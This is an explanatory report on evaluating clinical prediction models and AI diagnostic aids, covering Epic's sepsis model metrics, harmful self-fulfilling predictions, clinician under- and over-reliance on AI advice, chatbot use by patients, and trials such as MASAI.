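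When the researchers analyzed the results by hospital stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were right (the positive predictive value), or about six false alerts for each true one. They also analyzed the results by score. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

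Tuttle and colleagues argue that measuring performance by stay makes the model look better than it is, because the method treats two groups of patients differently. For those who develop sepsis, it uses only scores from shortly before onset, a period a nurse can't identify in advance. For everyone else, it uses the whole stay. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. Long stays without sepsis make the model look worse, since each extra day is another chance for a false alarm.

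The fall to 0.62 is unusually large. The AUROC by score was between 0.75 and 0.85 at the four health systems with a 12-hour limit, and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham with an eight-hour limit. The lack of localisation may explain part of the gap. The Tufts researchers also calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. This average doesn't measure how well the model ranks new arrivals above patients who have been in hospital for days, even though 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours.

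The number of alerts for each true one varies much less between hospitals. Tufts had about 25, and the four health systems had 21 to 35 with a 12-hour limit. The first version showed the same pattern in 2021. Staff at Michigan would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case if they responded only to each patient's first alert, but 109 if they reassessed patients every time the score passed 6 and looked for sepsis in the next four hours.

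The right method depends on what staff have to do when an alert fires. If an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of her stay, counting one result per stay is close to what staff experience. A nurse who has to go to the bedside for every alert needs the per-alert figure. But that figure can make the model look worse than it is, because an alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false under an eight-hour limit, and a repeat alert about a patient staff have just examined may take only seconds to dismiss.

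Hospitals often mute further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first. A simulated eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts at the four health systems, and Wong and colleagues' 2026 paper recommends muting for that reason. But in the Tufts data, an eight-hour mute lowered the AUROC by score from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, and the mute can then hide the alert that would have come just before onset. A hospital that reports only the drop in alerts would miss this effect.

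### Emergency patients and ward patients

Many of these studies combine ward patients with people who spent a few hours in the emergency department. At Mass General Brigham, the patient went home from the emergency department in 68% of encounters. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained wrist as lower risk than someone with pneumonia, and every such pair raises the AUROC.

The AUROC per encounter was 0.89 overall, but 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department. When the researchers grouped individual scores by the patient's location at the time, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Patients in intensive care are nearly all very ill, so there is less difference between them for a model to detect.

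Age has a similar effect. At Tufts, the AUROC by stay was 0.86 or 0.87 for patients up to 69 but 0.75 for those over 69. Nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis set off an alert. On a ward that mainly treats older people, the model's performance is likely to be closer to those results than to the hospital's overall figure.

### Epic's answer: localisation

Epic addresses the differences between hospitals mainly by advising each one to adapt the second version to its own patients. Patel and colleagues report that the company recommends using at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters to do so. Epic also leaves each hospital to choose its own threshold after testing the model locally.

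The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Mass General Brigham trained the model on about 250,000 of its own encounters and got an AUROC per encounter of 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the unadapted version at Tufts. The two groups have different patients, and their researchers applied the Sepsis-3 definition differently, so localisation may not explain the gap. All four health systems in the larger study had localised the model, so that study can't show what localisation added. A hospital could measure the effect by running both versions silently on the same patients.

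Training a model on local data also doesn't change how common sepsis is, so most alerts can still be false. Even after local training, fewer than half of the alerts at Mass General Brigham would have been correct at any threshold, including thresholds so high that few patients reached them.

A better version helps only the hospitals that install it. According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

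### What an AUROC tells a ward

An AUROC is useful for choosing between two models if researchers test both on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis and the same rules about which scores count. The comparison of Epic's two versions at four health systems meets those conditions, and it gives the organisations still using the first version a good reason to switch.

To decide whether to use the alerts at all, a ward needs to know how many it would get and how many would be right, which the AUROC doesn't show. On a ward with 30 patients, a model that checks each patient once an hour makes 720 checks a day. At Tufts, about 2% of scores after the first two hours were high enough for an alert. At that rate, the ward would get about 14 alerts a day. If 4% of them were right, staff would get a correct alert about once every two days, sometimes for a patient whom a doctor was already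 treating.

Fourteen alerts a day may be acceptable if a nurse only has to glance at a chart for each one. But staff will probably start to ignore the alerts, including the one that matters, if each requires blood tests and a doctor's visit.

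## Can a model stay accurate while its use harms patients?

It can, because doctors act on predictions. A doctor who reads that a patient is likely to die may treat her differently, and that can change whether she dies. Anyone who later checks the prediction is then comparing it with an outcome it helped to cause.

A self-fulfilling prediction leads people to act in ways that cause the predicted outcome, and a self-defeating one leads them to prevent it. Most medical warnings are meant to be self-defeating. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (Mertens, 2024) gives the example of a woman who learns she carries a gene mutation that raises her risk of breast cancer. She has her breast tissue removed, so the cancer can't develop there.

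### The radiotherapy example

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses a hypothetical case to show how a prediction can come true while its use harms patients. A medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the centre to treat fewer people. The centre decides to give radiotherapy only to the patients likely to live longest, assuming that for them the benefit outweighs the side effects.

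Researchers build a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the model predicts that they won't survive, and doctors stop giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so doctors are now withholding the treatment from the patients it was helping.

The table puts illustrative numbers on this, which do not come from the paper. It assumes 100 patients with each kind of tumour.

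| | Before the model | With the model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours, alive at six months | 70 (with radiotherapy) | 70 (with radiotherapy) |
| Fast-growing tumours, alive at six months | 50 (with radiotherapy) | 30 (without radiotherapy) |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A proof in the 2023 preprint of the same paper shows that when a model sorts patients into only two groups, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity here is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumours, and specificity is the share of deaths that were among patients with fast-growing ones. Before the model was used, sensitivity was 70 out of 120 and specificity was 50 out of 80, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. Afterwards both are 70 out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.70. It rises even though twenty more patients have died, because all the extra deaths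 were among patients the model had ranked lower.

If radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, as the preprint also assumes, the centre could have treated only the patients with fast-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 60%, with half as many people exposed to side effects. The model ranked patients' survival correctly, but the centre wrongly assumed that the patients with the best outlook had the most to gain from treatment.

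Doctors do use predictions in this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which are partly meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that seems futile. Their paper doesn't present evidence that these scores have caused deaths.

### What the theorem covers

The paper also proves that the radiotherapy case is one of a class. The proof assumes that doctors used to treat either everyone or no one. It assumes that the model adds one yes-or-no feature they had ignored, such as whether a tumour grows fast, and that doctors now treat only patients whose prediction is above a threshold. It also assumes that the proportion of patients with the feature stays the same.

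Under these conditions, only one group's treatment changes. The AUROC rises if that group's outcomes move further from the other group's, because the two groups become easier to tell apart, and falls if the outcomes move closer together. Whether the change is good for patients depends on whom doctors treated before and whom they treat now.

| Whom doctors treat with the model in use | Whom they treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
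|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the best predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at the highest risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at the highest risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre is in the top row. A rising AUROC is a bad sign in two of the four situations and a good sign in the other two, so a hospital can't interpret the change without knowing its own past practice. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for working out afterwards whether a model did harm when a hospital introduced it without proper testing. They don't recommend it for evaluating new models.

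Few real hospitals meet the assumptions. Doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, they often already know about the important features, and most models combine many measurements into a continuous risk estimate. The researchers leave these cases to future work, so a hospital shouldn't use the table to approve such a model.

One valid example is still enough to support a more modest conclusion, that a good AUROC after deployment doesn't show that patients are better off. A good AUROC before deployment doesn't show this either, since the conditions for harm don't depend on how accurate the model was on past data. The researchers' simulations produced harmful cases without extreme treatment effects, and in some of them the AUROC rose by more than 0.1. But the simulations kept the theorem's assumptions, so they can't show how often this happens in practice.

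### Why unchanged calibration can mean that nothing changed

A calibration check would have revealed the problem at the radiotherapy centre. A model well calibrated on past patients would have predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survived.

Requiring a model to stay calibrated after deployment may not be sensible. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if its use has not affected the outcome it predicts. Before deployment, a calibrated model's prediction for each group equals that group's survival under the old treatment. If the prediction still matches after deployment, survival hasn't changed, either because doctors are treating the group as they did before or because the treatment makes no difference to its survival.

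The researchers' conclusion that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions goes slightly too far. Suppose the centre had instead stopped treating patients with slow-growing tumours, whom radiotherapy did not help. Survival would have stayed at 70% and the model would have remained calibrated, but 100 people would have avoided the side effects. With more complicated models, many different patients also share the same predicted risk, so a new policy could help some and harm others without changing their average outcome.

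The direction of a calibration error is still useful. If fewer patients survive than a model predicted, the hospital should find out why. The model may not be the cause, though. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists changes in patients, treatments and the way staff record data as other reasons calibration drifts.

### When a useful warning looks wrong

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that warns when a ward patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. If doctors prevent the low blood pressure with fluids and hydrocortisone, the warning counts as a false alarm, like the alert in the earlier example that kept a patient with pneumonia out of intensive care.

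Suppose the model puts 100 patients at high risk and 100 at low risk. Without any warnings, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients would develop low blood pressure. With the warnings, doctors treat the high-risk patients early, and only 15 of them develop it. Total cases fall by half, from 50 to 25. But the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.56, and the share of warnings followed by low blood pressure falls from 40% to 15%. A hospital that judged the model by these two figures might switch it off, and 25 more patients would then develop low blood pressure.

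*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) gave this problem its usual name. A more effective treatment makes the warning that prompted it look less accurate.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that it could change how we interpret disappointing results such as those from the 2021 Michigan study of Epic's sepsis model. They give no evidence that it happened there, and a vendor could use the same argument to excuse any poor result.

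Hospitals can check in two ways whether successful treatment explains a drop in a model's accuracy. If the model runs silently, as Epic's second version did at Tufts Medicine, staff can't have acted on its predictions, so a poor result must have another cause. If staff do see the warnings, the hospital can record how often they act on them, as Balcarcel and colleagues recommend. Successful treatment can't explain the drop if staff mostly ignored the warnings.

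### Feedback loops in intensive care

When a model's accuracy drops, hospitals often retrain it on recent patients. At the radiotherapy centre, the retrained model would predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. It would now be perfectly calibrated, and the case for withholding radiotherapy would look stronger.

Balcarcel and colleagues extend this point with an invented case about ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital does not offer ECMO to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. A model trained on patients from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO and the patient dies. The same happens to similar patients, so the next version of the model, trained on their records, predicts a 0% chance. ECMO may have improved in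 the meantime, but the hospital won't find out whether it could now save these patients.

The coma patients Mertens describes are hypothetical too. A test predicts a poor outcome for two patients, doctors withdraw life support, and both die. One would have died anyway and the other would have recovered, but the hospital's records show two correct predictions. Most medical mistakes leave some sign, such as an allergic reaction to the wrong drug. Here the only sign would be a patient who unexpectedly kept breathing without the ventilator. Doctors who know this still face a hard choice, because continuing treatment can also harm the patient and others who need the bed.

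None of these papers reports a hospital where researchers measured such a loop, so the evidence for the mechanism is mostly logical, and nobody can yet say how many patients it has harmed. The lack of measured cases is weak reassurance, because the records would look much the same whether or not a loop existed.

Researchers have, however, found flaws in real models that could start a loop. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 58 studies of models that predict outcomes for ECMO patients. All 58 used data only from patients who had received ECMO, so the data could not show how anyone would have fared without it. Yet the stated main aim of 11 of these studies was to help doctors decide whether to start ECMO.

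Another real model predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. It rated people with asthma as low risk because hospitals had usually given them intensive treatment and they had done well. Sending them home would have taken away the treatment that kept their risk low.

French policy-makers almost left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people after misreading a different model, a British analysis of covid-19 deaths that linked current smoking to a lower risk of dying. The model also included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, so it probably attributed some of the harm from smoking to the disease. The analysts had warned against reading their results as cause and effect.

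### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

Van Geloven and colleagues argue that when a model is meant to guide treatment, each prediction should be for a specified treatment. The radiotherapy centre would then have had two predictions for every patient, one with radiotherapy and one without, and doctors could have seen who would benefit. With the illustrative numbers and the preprint's assumption about slow-growing tumours, a patient with a fast-growing tumour has a 50% chance of surviving with radiotherapy and a 30% chance without it. A patient with a slow-growing tumour has a 70% chance either way.

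Adding treatment to an ordinary model as one more input doesn't let it predict what would happen if a patient's treatment changed. PREDICT, a New Zealand model, estimates the five-year risk of heart disease and stroke. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it gives a risk of 11%. If a doctor changes the entry to say she doesn't take the medication, the estimate falls to 8%. This is no reason for her to stop taking it. People on the medication often have a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk, and the model doesn't include that history. Training the model only on people who don't take the medication would give about the same misleading 8%.

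To predict what would happen under each treatment, researchers need a fair comparison between people who received a treatment and people who didn't. Randomised trials provide one, but they are often small and exclude many of the patients doctors see. Ordinary medical records cover more people, but researchers have to account for everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and some of it may not be in the records.

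The radiotherapy centre would have a more basic problem because it had given every patient radiotherapy. No analysis of its records alone could have shown what would happen to patients who went without it.

If suitable data don't exist, a hospital can still use an ordinary model where the prediction doesn't determine a treatment that changes the risk. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest using it for care planning and psychological support.

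### Comparing outcomes with and without the model

A hospital can also measure whether patients do better when doctors have the model. The strongest test is a trial that randomly assigns the model to some hospitals or teams and not others. In the radiotherapy example, 60% of patients would survive where doctors didn't have the model and 50% where they did, even if its AUROC was high. Comparing the same hospital before and after it adopts the model is easier, but a new drug that raised survival by ten percentage points over the same period would hide the harm completely.

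Researchers don't always measure patients' outcomes. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, a review of 44 studies, found that 12 did not evaluate clinical outcomes, often reporting measures such as positive predictive value instead. Of the 32 that did, 22 found an improvement and 10 did not. These results don't suggest that predictive models usually do harm, though studies that find improvements may be more likely to be published.

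Trials are slow and expensive, and Balcarcel and colleagues point out that a model may be out of date by the time its trial ends. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes another option, in which a hospital chooses some patients who will not receive the treatment a model recommends. Their outcomes show what happens without the model's influence, and the hospital can use them to retrain the model. Deliberately withholding a recommended treatment is easier to justify while nobody knows whether following the model helps.

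## Does a model that scores well on its own improve people's decisions?

A model that scores well on its own doesn't necessarily improve people's decisions, because in most hospitals the model only gives advice and a person decides. There are three things to measure: how well the model does alone, how well the person does alone, and how well the person does with the model's help. Developers often publish the model's results and sometimes the person's. Patients depend on how well the person does with the model's help, which nobody can calculate from the other two results.

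### Why two scores don't predict the third

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people from the same pool used the same interface for several tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time on two of them, spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in photographs. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did alone.

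Suppose a person judging hotel reviews always chooses either her own answer or the AI's. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right about 40% of the time and at least one is right about 88% of the time. Her final accuracy could be anywhere from 40% to 88%, depending on how often she picks the right answer when they disagree. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

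### The average across 106 experiments

To find out how often the combination beats both, they pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that made all three measurements and were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A negative value means people using AI did worse than the comparison.

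| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

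In decision tasks, people choose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Most medical uses of AI in this report are decision tasks.

If a doctor has to make the final decision for legal or safety reasons, the hospital should use the comparison in the first row, between doctors who have the model and doctors who don't. On average, the model helped. The comparison in the second row matters if the hospital could let the model decide alone. It slightly understates how well the combination does relative to the better of the two alone, because the better of two measured scores is probably inflated by luck, like the winning clinics' scores in the earlier example.

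Neither average is a good guide to what a particular hospital should expect, because the results varied far more than chance would explain. The experiments are also too old to include today's language models. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a separate meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, which similarly found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

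### Good advice that doctors don't take

Two trials of language models show how much of a model's ability can go unused. In the first, published in 2024, researchers gave 50 US physicians up to six written cases. All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and a randomly assigned half could also use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores for diagnostic reasoning of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

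A newer model helped doctors more, but they still did worse than the model alone by a similar margin. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. Participants could list three possible diagnoses. Their lists included the correct one 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

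The doctors in the AI group gave an answer before they saw the suggestion and could then revise it. In 178 cases, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left the other 93 wrong. This failure to use good advice, called under-reliance, led to far more wrong diagnoses than bad advice did.

Only one of the 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. But GPT-5 was right about most cases, so its suggestions must also have been correct for many of those 69. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often a wrong suggestion would mislead a doctor.

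The trial also shows why researchers need a separate group without AI. Within the AI group, accuracy rose 32 percentage points, from 25.4% before the suggestion to 57.5% after it. But the group's final accuracy was only 20 points higher than that of doctors who never had AI. The doctors who expected help may have put less effort into their first answers.

Radiologists show under-reliance too. In a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI had a higher AUROC than 78% of them. Giving them its output did not improve their performance on average, though some did better and others did worse. The researchers attributed the lack of average improvement to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight.

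These results don't show that GPT-5 should replace kidney specialists. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that their cases presented selected information about a single diagnosis, whereas real records are incomplete and cluttered. In practice, a doctor has to collect the facts before she or the model can reason about them, and the trial didn't test that step.

### Bad advice that doctors follow

The opposite problem, over-reliance, appears when the model is wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, first for two patients without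 AI, then for six with an AI prediction.

For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. One version gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. They also randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had relied on. The Hospitalist gives the results for both groups.

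| Compared with 73% accuracy without AI | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model's heatmaps highlighted areas unrelated to the illness. The researchers expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the prediction, but the clinicians mostly did not. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant benefit from explanations across their experiments, so a vendor's promise that explanations will enable doctors to catch a model's errors deserves scepticism.

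If these effects held in a hospital, the model would do more harm than good once it gave biased predictions for more than about one patient in five, or one in three if its predictions came with explanations. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because the clinicians answered a web survey about written cases and the researchers had made the bias unusually strong.

Experience reduces the harm from wrong AI suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was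 wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

Testing people with an AI that is wrong 30% of the time after a perfect start is artificial, but a hospital could face something similar if a model worked well for months and then began to fail after a change in the records. Training may not stop clinicians from relying too much on such a model. A randomised trial mentioned in LSE's *Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026) found that clinicians who had completed a course on AI still relied on it too much.

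### Why agreement with the AI is a poor metric

A hospital can easily count how often doctors accept a model's suggestions, and a manager may take a high rate as a sign that the system works. In a hypothetical example, three doctors each see 100 patients and decide only whether each patient has pneumonia. The model is correct for 80 of each doctor's patients.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B | Doctor C |
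|---|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted, out of 80 | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement with the model | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Correct final decisions | 100% | 60% | 80% |

Doctor A makes no mistakes and Doctor B gets 40 patients wrong, yet they have the same agreement rate. Doctor C agrees with every suggestion and so adds nothing to the model. If the manager sets a target for agreement, Doctor A can reach it only by accepting suggestions she knows are wrong.

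The mammogram study is a real example of this problem. If radiologists who misrated a mammogram after a wrong AI suggestion always chose the suggested rating, the inexperienced group would have agreed with the AI on about 80% of the 40 mammograms and the very experienced group on about 74%. But the inexperienced group would have been right on about 62%, and the very experienced group on about 71%.

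Agreement also includes cases in which the doctor would have made the same decision without the model. Counting how often doctors change their minds removes those cases but still mixes good changes with bad ones. In the GPT-5 trial, doctors revised 47.4% of their answers, but that number alone doesn't show whether the revisions helped.

A hospital can still use the agreement rate as a warning. If doctors accept nearly every suggestion from a model known to be wrong one time in five, they have probably stopped checking it. To learn more, the hospital has to find out which suggestions were right, then calculate separate acceptance rates for right and wrong suggestions.

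### Members of the public and chatbots

Patients who consult a language model at home must decide what to tell it, and they have no doctor to filter its advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify the likely condition and choose what to do next. The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that used its usual sources of information.

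When tested alone, the models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) reports that they also identified conditions less accurately than the control group, who used their usual methods.

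The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), people often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back. For example, a benchmark, or standard test, might describe a man with a sudden, severe headache and a stiff neck, while the man might type only that he has a bad headache and ask which painkiller to take. A model that diagnoses the first case very well can still give him bad advice if it doesn't ask when the headache began.

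All three models date from 2024, and there seems to be no comparable randomised study of the public using models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models may be better at asking questions, so the 34.5% figure shouldn't be treated as a measure of current chatbots. Recent evidence, mainly from simulated patients, suggests that the problem persists.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) tested models in multi-turn consultations and analysed 943 failures by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 30% of them, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with suspected heart failure gets breathless lying down. In another 40%, the model had enough evidence but still hedged or recommended general tests. Models missed questions more often when the simulated patient described symptoms vaguely. *AIPatient Arena* (2026), which included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also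 found incomplete history-taking across model families, most often a failure to ask about past illnesses.

Simulated patients are cheaper than real ones and let researchers repeat the same consultation with every model. But Bean and colleagues found that simulated conversations didn't predict how their human participants would do, so simulations are better for finding faults than for estimating how many people a chatbot would help.

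### What exams and rubrics measure

A medical exam question supplies the relevant facts and usually a short list of answers, so it measures whether a model can connect those facts to the right option. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) cites a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

These questions can mislead even as tests of reasoning. In one experiment that Handler describes, researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A model that had worked out the answer from the case should still have been able to reject the remaining options, but accuracy fell, in some cases by more than a third. This suggests that the models had answered some questions correctly by recognising a familiar option. The new wording may also be harder for people, so the fall isn't an exact measure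 of memorisation.

Rubric-based tests come closer to real use. Experts list what a good response should contain, such as a warning to seek urgent care, and graders check each response against the list. Rahul Arora and colleagues, for example, evaluated models this way on thousands of realistic patient conversations. Unlike a multiple-choice exam, a rubric lets graders give credit for a clear explanation or a sensible question.

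But a rubric still measures the text the model produces, not whether a frightened patient understands the warning or goes to hospital. A rubric that gives a point for each item included can also favour long answers in which the one urgent instruction is hard to find. Scores also depend on the grader. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that clinicians and language models acting as judges disagreed over whether chatbot answers were complete.

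*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that anyone who uses such scores to justify deployment is making a claim about a stage the test left out, when a patient turns vague symptoms into a question. Licensing exams for doctors also leave out this stage, but medical schools cover it by watching students examine and question patients. A model that passes the exam has not necessarily learned those skills.

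Developers could gather the missing evidence by ranking several models by their benchmark scores and again by how well people do with their help. If the rankings agreed, the benchmark could replace the more expensive study with people. Until someone makes this comparison for a given benchmark, its most defensible use is to rule out models that lack the basic knowledge the task requires.

### What to measure when AI assists a decision

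The first measure is the quality of people's final decisions with the model, compared with decisions made without it. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, made this comparison using the records of 107 real patients suspected of having an inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, Google's experimental medical AI, and one without. Specialists who didn't know which assessment was which found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. Important content was missing from 17.8% and 37.4%, respectively.

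This is a good result for AI help, and the task called for open-ended answers, where Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI worked together best. However, only nine cardiologists took part, Google researchers helped run the trial, and nobody used these assessments to treat patients. The specialists also seem to have preferred the assisted responses partly because they were more comprehensive, which doesn't always make a response more useful.

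How people change their answers after seeing a model's advice explains why the final result is good or bad. A trial should count the wrong answers people corrected, the right answers they changed to wrong ones, and the right and wrong answers they kept. It should divide each count by the number of times that outcome was possible. A hospital may need to make the model's suggestions clearer if its doctors ignore good advice, or show fewer of them if its doctors accept bad advice.

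Time matters because a model that improves decisions but doubles the time they take may leave other patients waiting. Researchers should time decisions directly. Cardiologists said AMIE saved them time in 50.5% of cases, but in the 2024 trial of GPT-4, researchers recorded 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without, a difference that could be due to chance. A quick decision can also mean that nobody checked the model's suggestion. LSE reports a wider concern that health systems have become good at measuring the time AI saves but are much less able to measure its effect on patients.

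Patient outcomes are the closest of these measures to the goal and the hardest to collect. In Kenya, Penda Health and OpenAI introduced a system that checks urgent care visits in the background. Handler reports that it reduced errors in diagnosis and treatment across tens of thousands of patients. This evidence comes from real care, but fewer errors don't guarantee healthier patients, and OpenAI has an interest in the result.

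The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system assigned each scan to one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that screening with AI cut radiologists' reading by 44% and found 29% more cancers.

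Extra cancers found by screening could be harmless, so the trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for ruling out a rate more than 20% higher with AI. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

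MASAI didn't measure deaths, and its results are specific to the workflow it tested as well as the model. The AI system first divided up the reading, whereas in most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the AI gave a complete answer and a person decided whether to accept it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving AI only the parts of a task it does clearly better than people, but only three of their 106 experiments had tried this. A trial like MASAI can also miss slower effects, such as the decline in unaided performance that researchers have reported among doctors who regularly use AI in colonoscopy.

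## Which metrics suit a given decision?

A trial like MASAI is the best way to judge a model, but few hospitals can run one for every model a vendor offers. They usually have to rely on statistics from past patients, and which statistics are useful depends on what the hospital will do with a prediction. Before choosing statistics, a hospital can name the decision and its default, list the consequences of each kind of error, and then agree on a range of thresholds with the people affected.

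The guidance by Van Calster and colleagues, which compares 32 measures, includes a good example to follow. The researchers tested ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model mentioned earlier, on 894 women who had surgery, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

### From the decision to a threshold

All these women were going to have an operation, and surgeons had to decide whether each should have an extensive one, suited to cancer, or a conservative one. A model is useful only if it improves on the default, which is what clinicians would do for every patient without a prediction. On an ordinary ward the default is to leave patients alone, so an early warning score is useful only if the extra visits it prompts are worthwhile. About half of these tumours were malignant, so the default might well be an extensive operation for everyone. ADNEX would then be useful only if the women it spared an extensive operation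 were better off without it.

Undertreating a woman with cancer is usually worse than giving a woman with a benign tumour a more extensive operation than she needs, and the decision threshold reflects how much worse. To set the threshold, a hospital can ask how many women with benign tumours it would put through the extensive operation so that one more woman with cancer gets it. If the answer is nine, the extensive operation is worthwhile for any group in which at least one woman in ten has cancer, so the threshold is a predicted risk of 10%.

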